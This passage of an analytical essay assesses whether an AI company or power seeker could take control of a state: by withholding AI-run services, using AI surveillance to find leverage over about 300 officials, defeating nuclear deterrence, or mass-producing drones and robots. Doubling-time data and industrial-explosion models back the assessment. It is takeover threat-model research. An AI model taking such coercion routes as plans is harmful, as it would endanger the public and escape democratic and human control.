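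Whole countries have given in to threats. In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, where Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed his country away before dawn. The threat saved Hitler a battle, but he still had to occupy the country. German troops were already crossing the border when Hácha signed, and they stayed for six years.

Withholding services would suit an AI company better than threatening violence. Schelling notes that landlords find it safer to evict a tenant by turning off the water than by using their fists. In 1945 President Truman got French troops to leave part of northern Italy by stopping the supplies their army depended on. A company whose AI ran a country's banks, hospitals and ports could refuse service in the same way. Until the state found a replacement, the company might win a great deal, such as a law it wanted or the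 end of an investigation. The state could respond by sending police to the company's buildings.

Threats of mass killing work better for deterring outsiders than for controlling a population. North Korea's nuclear weapons help deter an invasion, while the government controls its own people with police, informers and camps. A power seeker that already held a country could similarly use a weapon of mass destruction to stop foreign governments from helping its opponents.

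### Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state that threatened other countries could face nuclear retaliation from some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might remove that deterrent. It might locate missile submarines at sea, pinpoint mobile launchers on land, or improve missile defense enough to stop whatever missiles survived a first strike.

Suppose an attacker tries to disarm a country that has 200 nuclear warheads on submarines and mobile launchers. If the attacker destroys 95 percent of them on the first day and shoots down 90 percent of the remaining ten, one warhead still gets through on average, which is enough to destroy the center of a large city. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 200, the attacker must reduce each warhead's chance of arriving to about 1 in 1,900, which requires both the first strike and the missile defense to be roughly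 98 percent effective. Russia deploys around 1,700 strategic warheads. Failures would also come in clusters, because missing a single submarine could leave dozens of warheads intact. And the attacker could not rehearse the attack under real conditions.

Patell and Guest conclude that it is "not at all clear" that AI could give any state such an advantage, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. That seems right for the next few years, but it is less certain if AI does decades of military research in a few years. A ruler who cared little about losing a city could also settle for an imperfect advantage. Rivals might attack data centers, which are easier to hit than submarines, while the lead was still growing.

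The threat of nuclear retaliation protects one state from another, but it does not help a government whose own generals or AI supplier are plotting against it in the capital.

### A group threatens a few hundred officials

The threat looks much stronger if it is aimed at the 300 or so people who matter most: ministers, senior judges, generals, police chiefs and the heads of the main broadcasters. Killing or ruining one of them leaves the rest to rule through, so the power seeker can carry out the threat without destroying what they want to control. Each demand can be specific, and officials can see that those who comply are left alone.

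In Colombia, a few thousand criminals used bribes and murder to change the constitution of a country of more than 30 million people. In the 1980s drug traffickers led by Pablo Escobar wanted the government to stop extraditing them to the United States for trial. They offered bribes and killed those who stood in their way, including a justice minister, many judges and a leading presidential candidate. In June 1991 an assembly writing a new constitution voted to ban the extradition of Colombians. Escobar surrendered the same day and was held in a comfortable prison he had designed himself.

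But the demand was narrow and mainly required officials not to act. Escobar never chose the budget or commanded the army. After he walked out of his prison in 1992, the state hunted him down, and in 1997 it restored extradition. Sicily's Mafia fared worse. After it murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992, the Italian government sent thousands of soldiers to the island and caught the Mafia's leader within months.

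Superior AI would help with much of the work of ruling by threat. Software that could read a country's messages might reveal which officials had debts, secrets or sick children. It could also detect early who was about to defy the ruler, so the ruler would seldom have to carry out a threat and could keep up the threats for years with few resources.

A secret campaign of threats against officials depends on none of them reporting it. If each of 300 officials had a 1 percent chance of reporting the threat to somebody who could act on it, the chance that none of them did would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be 74 percent. An AI that picked its targets well might get closer to 74 percent, but officials who learned that others were also being threatened would have a reason to act together. An open campaign doesn't need secrecy, but officials can resign, flee or surround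 themselves with guards, and the state can replace them.

Ruling by threat works best for a ruler who already has guards. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called a meeting of senior members of his party and had the names of 68 of them read out. Security men led each one from the hall. He had 22 of them shot and made other senior members join the firing squads. The survivors gave him little trouble, but his security service already controlled the building when he called the meeting.

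### Silence and work

A ruler can keep people quiet by threatening them, because staying quiet takes no effort and they can see every day that it keeps them safe. Threats are less effective at getting people to work, because a frightened worker can work slowly and badly. Rulers have extracted work by force on a huge scale, but only with close supervision. Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign laborers in 1944, and it used camps, guards and foremen to make them work. Software could take over some of the supervision, particularly of people who work at a screen, but it would be harder to detect whether a plumber was stalling.

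Rulers who don't occupy a country usually govern it through officials who comply, so they only have to threaten those at the top. A clerk or police officer who gets an order from the usual minister may not know that somebody is blackmailing the minister. The ruler doesn't have to bring a large force, but still relies on the state's own police and clerks being willing to obey.

Denmark shows how that willingness can run out. Its government surrendered within hours on April 9, 1940, with German bombers over Copenhagen. Under the occupation, Danish ministers, police and courts continued to run the country, and Danish farms supplied food to Germany. In the summer of 1943 strikes and sabotage spread. The Germans demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for saboteurs, and the government refused and stopped governing. A year later the Germans, who no longer trusted the Danish police either,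 deported about 2,000 officers to concentration camps and had to patrol the country with their own men and a force of Danish collaborators.

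## How fast countries have expanded weapons production

Germany already had soldiers to send when the Danish government stopped cooperating. A power seeker without an army would have to build a substitute, and premise 3 is that this takes years. Several governments have tried to multiply their weapons production as fast as they could, and their results are a rough test of this premise.

The easiest way to compare them is the doubling time, meaning how long output takes to double. If output grows from N₁ to N₂ over a time *t*, then

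doubling time = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. A factory that triples its output in two years has a doubling time of 2 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 15 months. The formula assumes steady growth, which real programs rarely manage. It also flatters anyone who starts from almost nothing. A workshop that goes from ten drones a year to 1,000 has a doubling time of less than two months, but it has still made only 1,000 drones.

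### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

The United States provides the most famous case. These are approximate figures for military aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft built | Doubling time since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | – |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 8 months |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 6 years |

Over the whole period, output doubled every 11 months. Some historians' tables include civilian aircraft, so they start at about 5,900 in 1939, which gives a doubling time of 15 months. The last row overstates the slowdown, because factories were switching to heavy bombers. Measured by weight, output rose by nearly half in 1944.

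Much of the preparation came before the boom in aircraft production. By the time President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, France and Britain had been ordering American aircraft and engines for about two years, and their money had paid for some of the extra factory space. American output of machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that cut and shape metal parts, rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942. It then fell, while aircraft output kept rising for two more years on the tools already installed. Aircraft makers also had to find and train workers. Their workforce grew from well under 100,000 in 1939 to about two million, including those making engines and propellers, by late 1943.

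The growth in the table depended on an earlier expansion that the table does not show. A country starting from the same 2,100 aircraft without the foreign orders or the tool industry would probably have taken considerably longer to expand production as much.

### Willow Run

The Willow Run plant near Detroit shows how long a single large factory can take. Ford built it to make the B-24, a four-engine bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed and was already producing in San Diego. Ford's engineers visited San Diego in January 1941 and decided they could build bombers on a moving line, as they built cars, at a rate of one an hour.

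Ford broke ground on the bomber plant in April 1941. It then had to make thousands of dies, jigs and fixtures (the shaped tools that stamp parts and hold them in position). It chose hard steel dies, which suit long production runs but are slow to change. The Army kept changing the bomber's design as reports came in from combat, and each change could mean new tooling. Many recruits also soon quit, because the plant stood among farms with little housing nearby. The first bombers left the line in the autumn of 1942, about a year and a half after the groundbreaking, and Ford completed only a few dozen that year.

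Employment at Ford's Willow Run bomber plant peaked at about 42,000 in 1943. Ford moved some of the work to other factories, and in the spring of 1944 Willow Run built more than 400 bombers in a month. Reaching that rate took three years from groundbreaking, even though Ford had an existing design, decades of experience in mass production and a government that would pay almost any price.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for premise 3. But it concerns a machine that has hundreds of thousands of parts and needed a building made for it. The premise would be much weaker if a useful weapon needed neither.

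### Ukrainian drones, 2022 to 2026

A small attack drone needs neither. Ukraine made very few in 2022, though estimates differ. The lowest count comes from StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group that drew on a government report. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) explains that this count covers officially approved models and leaves out drones that charities, city councils and military units ordered for themselves. UNITED24 Media gives 3,000 to 5,000 for 2022, from a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, the government's defense technology program. For later years, the highest consistent estimates are in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the wider estimates.

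| Year | Approved models only | Wider estimates | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | 3,000–5,000 | – |
| 2023 | 415,000 | 800,000 | under 2 months |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | 2.2 million | 8 months |
| 2025 | – | at least 4 million | 14 months |
| 2026 | – | 10 million (Zelensky) | 9 months |

The jump from 2022 to 2023 is large mostly because production started from a tiny base, and counts for 2023 range from 300,000 to 800,000. From 2023 onwards, the wider estimates imply that production doubled about every ten months. That is close to the rate for American aircraft in the Second World War, but it happened in a much poorer country that was under bombardment.

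In June 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was due to make about 10 million drones by the end of the year, according to bigmir)net's *Зеленський анонсував виготовлення 10 млн дронів* (2026). He went further in a speech on July 15, saying "We are producing 10 million drones a year" and that 20 million would follow, according to the text on his official website, the President of Ukraine's *The President* (2026). In January, his deputy defense minister had planned for 7 million.

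### Capacity, contracts and deliveries

Ukrainian officials quote figures for capacity, contracts and deliveries, and newspapers often report any of these as production. Capacity is what factories could make at full output if someone paid for it, contracts are what the government has ordered, and deliveries are what the army has received.

In 2024 Zelensky told foreign arms makers that Ukraine could produce 4 million drones a year but had contracted for 1.5 million in the first three quarters (Michigan Public, 2024). The defense ministry ordered 1.6 million over the whole year, and 1.28 million had arrived by the time Militarnyi published *In 2025, the Ukrainian Defense Forces started receiving about 200 thousand drones*. Scroll.media's *Ukraine Can Produce 10 Million Drones Per Year* reports that in March 2025 Zelensky's adviser on strategic industries said firms could make 5 million first-person-view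 (FPV) drones a year but had made only 2 million in 2024 because the government had not ordered more. In the same article, a deputy defense minister claims that Ukraine could make 10 million drones of all kinds a year. Zelensky did not say Ukraine was making that many until well over a year later.

The gap between capacity and deliveries persisted in 2025. The armed forces expected to receive 3 million FPVs that year, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). But by January 2026 more than 160 Ukrainian companies could together make over 8 million a year, according to *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026). Capacity has usually been two to three times what the army received, so quoting capacity as output would exaggerate by about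 that much.

The best check on Zelensky's figure of 10 million is a defense ministry release from October 2026, which gives ratios but no totals. Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 54 percent more FPVs since January than in all of 2025, and that FPV deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) presents the second ratio as a 370 percent rise in production, but the ratio measures deliveries, and growth of 3.7 times is a rise of 270 percent.

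The agency supplied 2.4 million FPVs in 2025. If 1.5 to 1.8 million had arrived by early October, which is a guess, and the ministry compared the same months of each year, the agency had received 5.6 to 6.7 million by early October 2026, a pace of 7 to 9 million a year. That fits the 8 to 9 million FPVs that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in November. RBC-Ukraine reports that his estimate covered only FPVs and that he said there were even more drones of other types, which would put his total well above Zelensky's. But this is one soldier's estimate, and Zelensky had no obvious reason to understate the number.

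The contracts suggest a smaller increase than the deliveries do. If the agency ordered about as many FPVs in 2025 as it received, a 54 percent increase brings orders to 3.7 million, or about 5 million over a full year. That is too few to account for the deliveries unless factories were also filling a large backlog of old orders. The value of contracts for drones of all types only doubled in the first half of the year, to 333.6 billion hryvnias, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026). Volunteers and individual units also buy drones, so the agency's contracts do not cover every order.

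A total of 6 to 10 million drones for 2026 therefore seems reasonable, with Zelensky's figure at the top of the range. This would imply a doubling time of 9 to 21 months since 2025. Battlefield results also suggest fast growth. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Ukraine's recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, although pilots also fly more in October's weather than in January's.

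### Ground robots and long-range drones

Production of some heavier machines has grown just as quickly. Ukrainian firms made two ground robots for carrying supplies in 2022, 200 ground robots in 2023 and 3,000 in 2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Hubina reports that almost 15,000 reached the army in 2025, three times the previous year's deliveries, which would put the 2024 figure at about 5,000 rather than 3,000. The doubling time was five to eight months, depending on which 2024 figure is used. Wheeled and tracked robots are closer than FPVs to the machines a power seeker would need for patrols and guard duty, so their growth bears more directly on premise 3. The 2025 deliveries still amounted to only about one robot for every 2,500 Ukrainians.

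Production of long-range drones has also grown quickly, although they are larger and need engines and navigation equipment. The Ukrainian army received 6,000 in the first 11 months of 2024, or about 18 a day (Polonska, *Russia makes 6,000 Shaheds by Sept. 2024*, 2024). By August 2026 Ukraine was averaging about 300 a day, against a goal of 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). Zelensky said that month that Ukraine had the capacity to make more and lacked only the money (The Kyiv Independent, *'We need more money'*, 2026).

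Russia expanded production of its Shahed-type drones in a similar way. Under a deal with Iran, a factory in the Alabuga industrial zone, east of Moscow, began by assembling Iranian kits and gradually made more of the drone itself. By September 2024 Russia had made 6,000 that year, Polonska reports, a pace of about 8,000 a year. A year later it could make about 30,000 a year and might double that in 2026, according to a New York Times report cited by RBC-Ukraine. Going from 8,000 to 30,000 in a year implies a doubling time of about six months, though the second figure is capacity rather than output. The fivefold rise in one-way attack drones launched in 2025 implies a doubling time of about five months, but it includes cheap decoys that carry little or no explosive.

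### Shells, missiles and Replicator

Artillery shells are much simpler than drones, yet Western countries have struggled to increase shell production. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American factories made about 14,400 standard 155 mm shells a month. The US Army set a goal of 100,000 a month by late 2025 but was making about 40,000 in the middle of that year. That is a doubling time of a little over two years. Europe promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 and had delivered roughly half by then. Kyiv Post blames the shortfall partly on production delays and partly on arguments over whose factories would get the orders.

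Production of air defense missiles grows more slowly still. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin, which makes the newest interceptor for the Patriot system, agreed with the Pentagon on a seven-year plan to raise output from about 600 a year to 2,000. If it reached that rate in five years, the doubling time would be almost three years. Ukraine's output of interceptor drones, which do part of the same job against slower targets, rose from almost none to more than 1,500 a day by the winter of 2025–26, according to UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026).

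The United States has also found it hard to build drones in quantity. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, mainly for a war against China. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports, at a cost of about $1 billion over two budget years. The Ukrainian government set aside $2 billion in 2024 for at least a million FPVs, Michigan Public reports. The comparison is a little unfair because Replicator's drones had to fly much farther and some of its vessels were new designs, but it suggests that money and engineering talent do not produce large numbers quickly if the buyer insists on expensive models and the factories are not already running. Even in early 2026 American industry made only about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan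 Press cites.

### Why some weapons double faster

An FPV drone is assembled from mass-produced parts such as small electric motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards, most of which come from China. The assembler needs only a table, a soldering iron and some training, so producers can double output by doubling the number of workstations. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study by a Polish state research institute, describes how many Ukrainians assembled drones in home workshops early in the war. Losing one workshop to a Russian missile had little effect on total output. The number of aerospace companies founded each year, most of them drone makers, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, and another 107 were founded in the first four months of 2025.

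Ukraine produced drones in volume partly by tolerating failure, which military buyers seldom do in peacetime. Its drone forces flew more than 250 models of uneven quality. When the government required certificates from suppliers in December 2024, purchasing took longer and officials had new opportunities for bribery, OSW reports.

A shell needs a forged steel body, explosive filling, a propellant charge and a fuze, so doubling the supply of three of these does not increase output if the fourth stays the same. Explosives production is the slowest to expand. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and ordered a new plant only in November 2024, with production planned for 2028. The work requires a purpose-built plant, designed so that an accident in one building does not set off the next. Rocket motors and seekers similarly limit missile production, because they come from a few specialized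 suppliers with long waiting lists.

Willingness to pay explains part of the difference too. Companies were reluctant to build shell factories that might stand idle once the war in Ukraine ended, and Western governments took a long time to sign contracts that removed that risk. In the Second World War, the American government paid for dozens of new explosives and ammunition plants and had most of them running within about two years. A state that is frightened enough can therefore expand shell production much faster than Western countries recently have, although it still needs a year or two.

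FPV drones have this problem too, because each one carries an explosive charge, and a producer that copied only the electronics would have drones that could observe but not attack. Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026 and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures reported by RBC-Ukraine.

### Without a state's budget, laws or workforce

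A government backed every fast expansion described above. A leading AI company could easily replace some of that support, such as funding. At $500 each, 10 million FPVs cost $5 billion, and the largest technology companies spend many times that on data centers every year.

In March 2023 Ukraine simplified its rules for buying drones, which let small firms sell directly to the military. A private group in a country at peace would find this legal support hard to replace. It can order motors and cameras, but it cannot lawfully buy military explosives by the ton for a private army. This restriction matters most for attack, because consumer drones can be used to watch people without explosives.

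Ukraine also had many volunteers, who assembled drones unpaid or gave money for parts because their country was under attack. Few people would do that for a company director's coup. Coercion and deceit can replace some of these volunteers. The Alabuga factory in Russia used teenage students, and journalists found that it had also recruited young African women with offers of study and ordinary jobs. Some of the women learned only on arrival that they would be making weapons. But Alabuga had the support of the Russian police, which a director planning a coup might not have.

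Starting size matters at least as much as speed. If a group makes *r* drones a month at the start and output doubles every *T* months, the total it has made after *t* months is

total = (*r* × *T* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1)

If output doubles every ten months, as it did in Ukraine, a group that starts at 1,000 drones a month needs two and a half years to make 100,000 in total and five years to make a million. At the same growth rate, a company that already makes 100,000 a month needs less than eight months to make a million. Premise 3 therefore applies much more strongly to newcomers than to a large manufacturer of consumer drones or electronics, which already has the production lines, suppliers and staff. Ford was in a similar position in 1941, but a bomber differs from a car much more than an attack drone differs from a camera drone.

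Better AI could shorten some delays. It might have spotted errors in Willow Run's tooling before anyone cut steel, and it could train new workers faster or redesign a weapon around parts that are in stock. It would do less to speed up pouring concrete, making presses or safely testing an explosives plant. It also would not supply the workers, unless machines could do the assembling too.

A president faces few of these obstacles and could order 100,000 attack drones for the army, with the war in Ukraine as a good reason. Ukraine makes 10 million a year, or 100,000 in less than four days.

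## How fast robots could build more robots

Ukraine's drone makers and America's wartime aircraft plants could add machines and floor space, but they had to recruit workers from the existing population. This limit is part of the reason for premise 3, that the machines take years to build. The main reply is that an industrial explosion would remove the limit, because each batch of robots would add to the workforce that makes the next.

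### The feedback loop and its three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how robots might build more robots. One factory would make motors, another would make the machines that wind the motors, and others would make steel and circuit boards. Robots would build, run and repair all of these factories. Together the factories could reproduce everything they consist of, although no single factory or robot could copy itself.

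Davidson and Hadshar expect the process of robots building more robots to begin after AI has become very good at mental work. They expect it to go more slowly than the improvement of AI, because robots are harder to copy than programs. They divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and software tells each worker what to do next and how to improve. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, so coaching might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple output. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could move into factories and construction, which might double the number of manual workers.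 Multiplying these three factors gives 12, which they round to 10.

That is probably much too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses related data in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts. An American factory near the top of its industry gets about 50 percent more out of the same inputs than the average factory. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest comes from factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. That would raise productivity by less than 20 percent, while Davidson and Hadshar assume a gain of 200 percent. The two estimates may use different definitions of productivity, but the difference is large. Doubling the number of workers would also not double output without more machines and materials.

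In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that robots building robots could cut the doubling time to about one year.

One estimate starts from what factories produce now. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so in principle they could reproduce those buildings and equipment in about two years. Part of that value now goes to wages, but using robots to run the factories at night should more than offset this. Expert AI management might then speed up production another two to four times.

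The other way is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Robots could not multiply that fast, because that would require building new factories within weeks. Allowing for construction raises the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing human engineers with AI lowers it to about one year.

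Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious about the real world, where they expect the first doublings of the number of robots to take a few years each. Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience and robots became cheaper. They think the number would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that can build a very wide range of things. Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could ever double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. But none of these organisms makes steel, and nobody knows how to design a tiny machine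 that could. Premise 3 therefore depends mostly on the second stage.

### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the second stage. Binder assumes that AI can do any mental work a person can, at a competitive cost, and that nobody invents anything else. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s.

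Binder uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Officials ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries and show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Military planners began using the method after the Second World War to study how quickly industry could switch to making weapons.

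The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output, and *g* the growth rate. Then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*Ax* is the materials and services that industries use up, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the largest *g* at which the equation balances with every industry producing something.

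With only one industry, the equation becomes simple division. For illustration, suppose that making a dollar's worth of goods uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, which leaves 40 cents to invest. If the industry needs 60 cents of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, it can grow at a rate of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, a year. At that rate it doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.67, or slightly over a year. Binder does the same calculation by computer for 402 industries at once and also gets about a year.

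Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and use most of the rest to replace old equipment. Building many more factories makes little sense when nobody is available to work in them. Robots would supply that labor cheaply. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the results as Binder adds one complication after another. The table converts his growth rates to doubling times.

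| Assumptions, each added to those above | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes one month to start producing, buildings six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume about half of what the economy could invest | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

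This is why Binder says the economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays. His article also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, a little faster than the last row of the table, which includes the delays and the more expensive energy.

Robots make up only about 1.4 percent of such an economy's output, and data centers make up even less. Construction and machinery together account for more than a third, with machinery's share 16 times what it is today. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy's doubling time with today's working hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

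Redesigning factories for robots could speed up growth. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and cheap robot labor might make older methods economical again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months, though he is much less sure of some changes than of others.

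### Why the first doubling is slow

These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mainly of machine tools, steel mills and power plants. Real economies mostly produce things like meals, haircuts and houses, so they would grow much more slowly at first.

A toy economy has 100 machines, of which 90 make consumer goods and 10 make machines. Each of those 10 makes one extra machine a year, besides replacing worn-out ones. Until now nobody has bought the extra machines, because there were no workers to run them. Once robots can run them, the owners keep consumer goods output at its present level and use every new machine to make more machines.

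| Year | Machines making consumer goods | Machines making machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| 4 | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| 5 | 90 | 320 | 410 |

The machine-making sector doubles every year from the start, but the total takes about three and a half years to double the first time, a year and a half the second time, and about 14 months the third.

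Binder's full model behaves similarly. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds the fastest route from today's American economy to one built for growth, without letting anyone's living standards fall. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity takes longest, because power plants need a lot of equipment and the country already uses a lot of power. Energy, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the size of the economy, takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Repurposing existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because most are houses or are already making things people need.

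Four years may be optimistic, because it is the best a single planner could do starting on the day AI can do every job, and no real economy has such a planner. But companies will probably have built many robots and power plants before then, which could shorten the time.

For coercive force, though, the number of robots matters more than the size of the economy. In Binder's model, the United States passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year. An old rule of thumb for suppressing an uprising calls for 20 armed personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, which is fewer than seven million for the whole country. So in this model there could be enough robots for an occupation before the economy had doubled once, if they could do the work and one person controlled them all. Both conditions would be hard to meet. Robots that can pour concrete may still be unable to arrest people, and most of the robots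 would be busy building the economy.

### From 50,000 robots a year to a million

Humanoid robots give an idea of the numbers in the nearer future. Counterpoint Research expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 in 2026, up 210 percent from 2025 (Yicai, *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%*, 2026). IDC counted 432 percent more shipments in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). The table shows how many robots the world would have built in total at three growth rates, starting from 50,000 in 2026.

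| Year | Output doubles yearly | Output grows 210 percent a year | Output grows 432 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 150,000 | 205,000 | 316,000 |
| 2028 | 350,000 | 686,000 | 1.7 million |
| 2029 | 750,000 | 2.2 million | – |
| 2030 | 1.55 million | – | – |

The total passes one million in the fifth year if output doubles every year, and in the third year if it keeps growing at the rate of early 2026. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) forecast growth of nearly 95 percent a year, which is close to doubling.

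The 432 percent case is very unlikely because it requires factories to make 1.4 million humanoids in 2028 alone. Denain and Rivière think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027. They do not consider robots building robots, but they doubt that the present pace will last. Doubling each year, or slightly faster, seems a better guess.

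Robots that could do factory work would not speed up robot production much at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories and 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which China and the United States could each find easily. The delays come from expanding the supply of parts and from building the factories, which takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Using existing car plants might shorten the wait. Todd notes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. Half of that weight would be enough for over 800 million 80-kilogram robots a year. Weight is a crude measure, however, because a robot has far more precision joints than a car.

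So this reply does little to weaken premise 3 for the next few years. The industrial explosion becomes important later, once there are enough robots to do the mining, construction and parts-making as well.

### Objections to the industrial explosion

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argues against a forecast that robot factories will quickly cover the Nevada desert. Factories need materials, which someone has to mine and transport, and no country can make more of a complicated product without making more of every component. The essay concludes that a robot revolution will take "decades at best".

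This is a good objection to simple extrapolations of robot sales, but it is much weaker against Binder, whose tables count what every industry needs from every other. Those tables are the reason his first doubling takes four years. But they treat all of an industry's products as one, so they can miss a bottleneck inside an industry. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the most advanced computer chips could be such a case, because making them takes a very long and complex chain of suppliers. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so extra spending could make up for long waits. Neither had studied chips in detail, so the question is still open.

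Economists have a more general version of the objection. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so the "weak links" keep total output finite even if the output of other tasks is unlimited. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could leave the other 19 tasks to machines. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that workers can go wherever they are needed. In Lee's example of a mine in Chile, a person has to be at the mine to do the 1 percent of the work a robot can't.

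Lee also raises tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip factories is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Tacit knowledge is a bigger problem for an AI trying to survive without people than for a company or state that still employs the engineers.

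Repair is perhaps the most practical objection. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. If a robot takes six weeks to earn its price, it has to last longer than that or be cheap to mend. Human workers last for decades, and their cuts heal. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where the company Starship ran small delivery robots on the sidewalks. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason. Binder's case with robots and computers at ten times the cost roughly allows for robots that wear out early, though not for robots that spend most of their time being repaired. In that case, his economy still doubles in about two years.

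The most important objection is to the starting assumption that AI can already do all mental work. Binder says that current systems are not close to this and that he has failed to automate his own job. Vasco Grilo raised the objection when he recommended Binder's work to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, along with Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is, which seems fair. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory and concluded that automating production completely would raise growth dramatically, but this too is a conclusion about what would happen if production were automated, not how likely that is.

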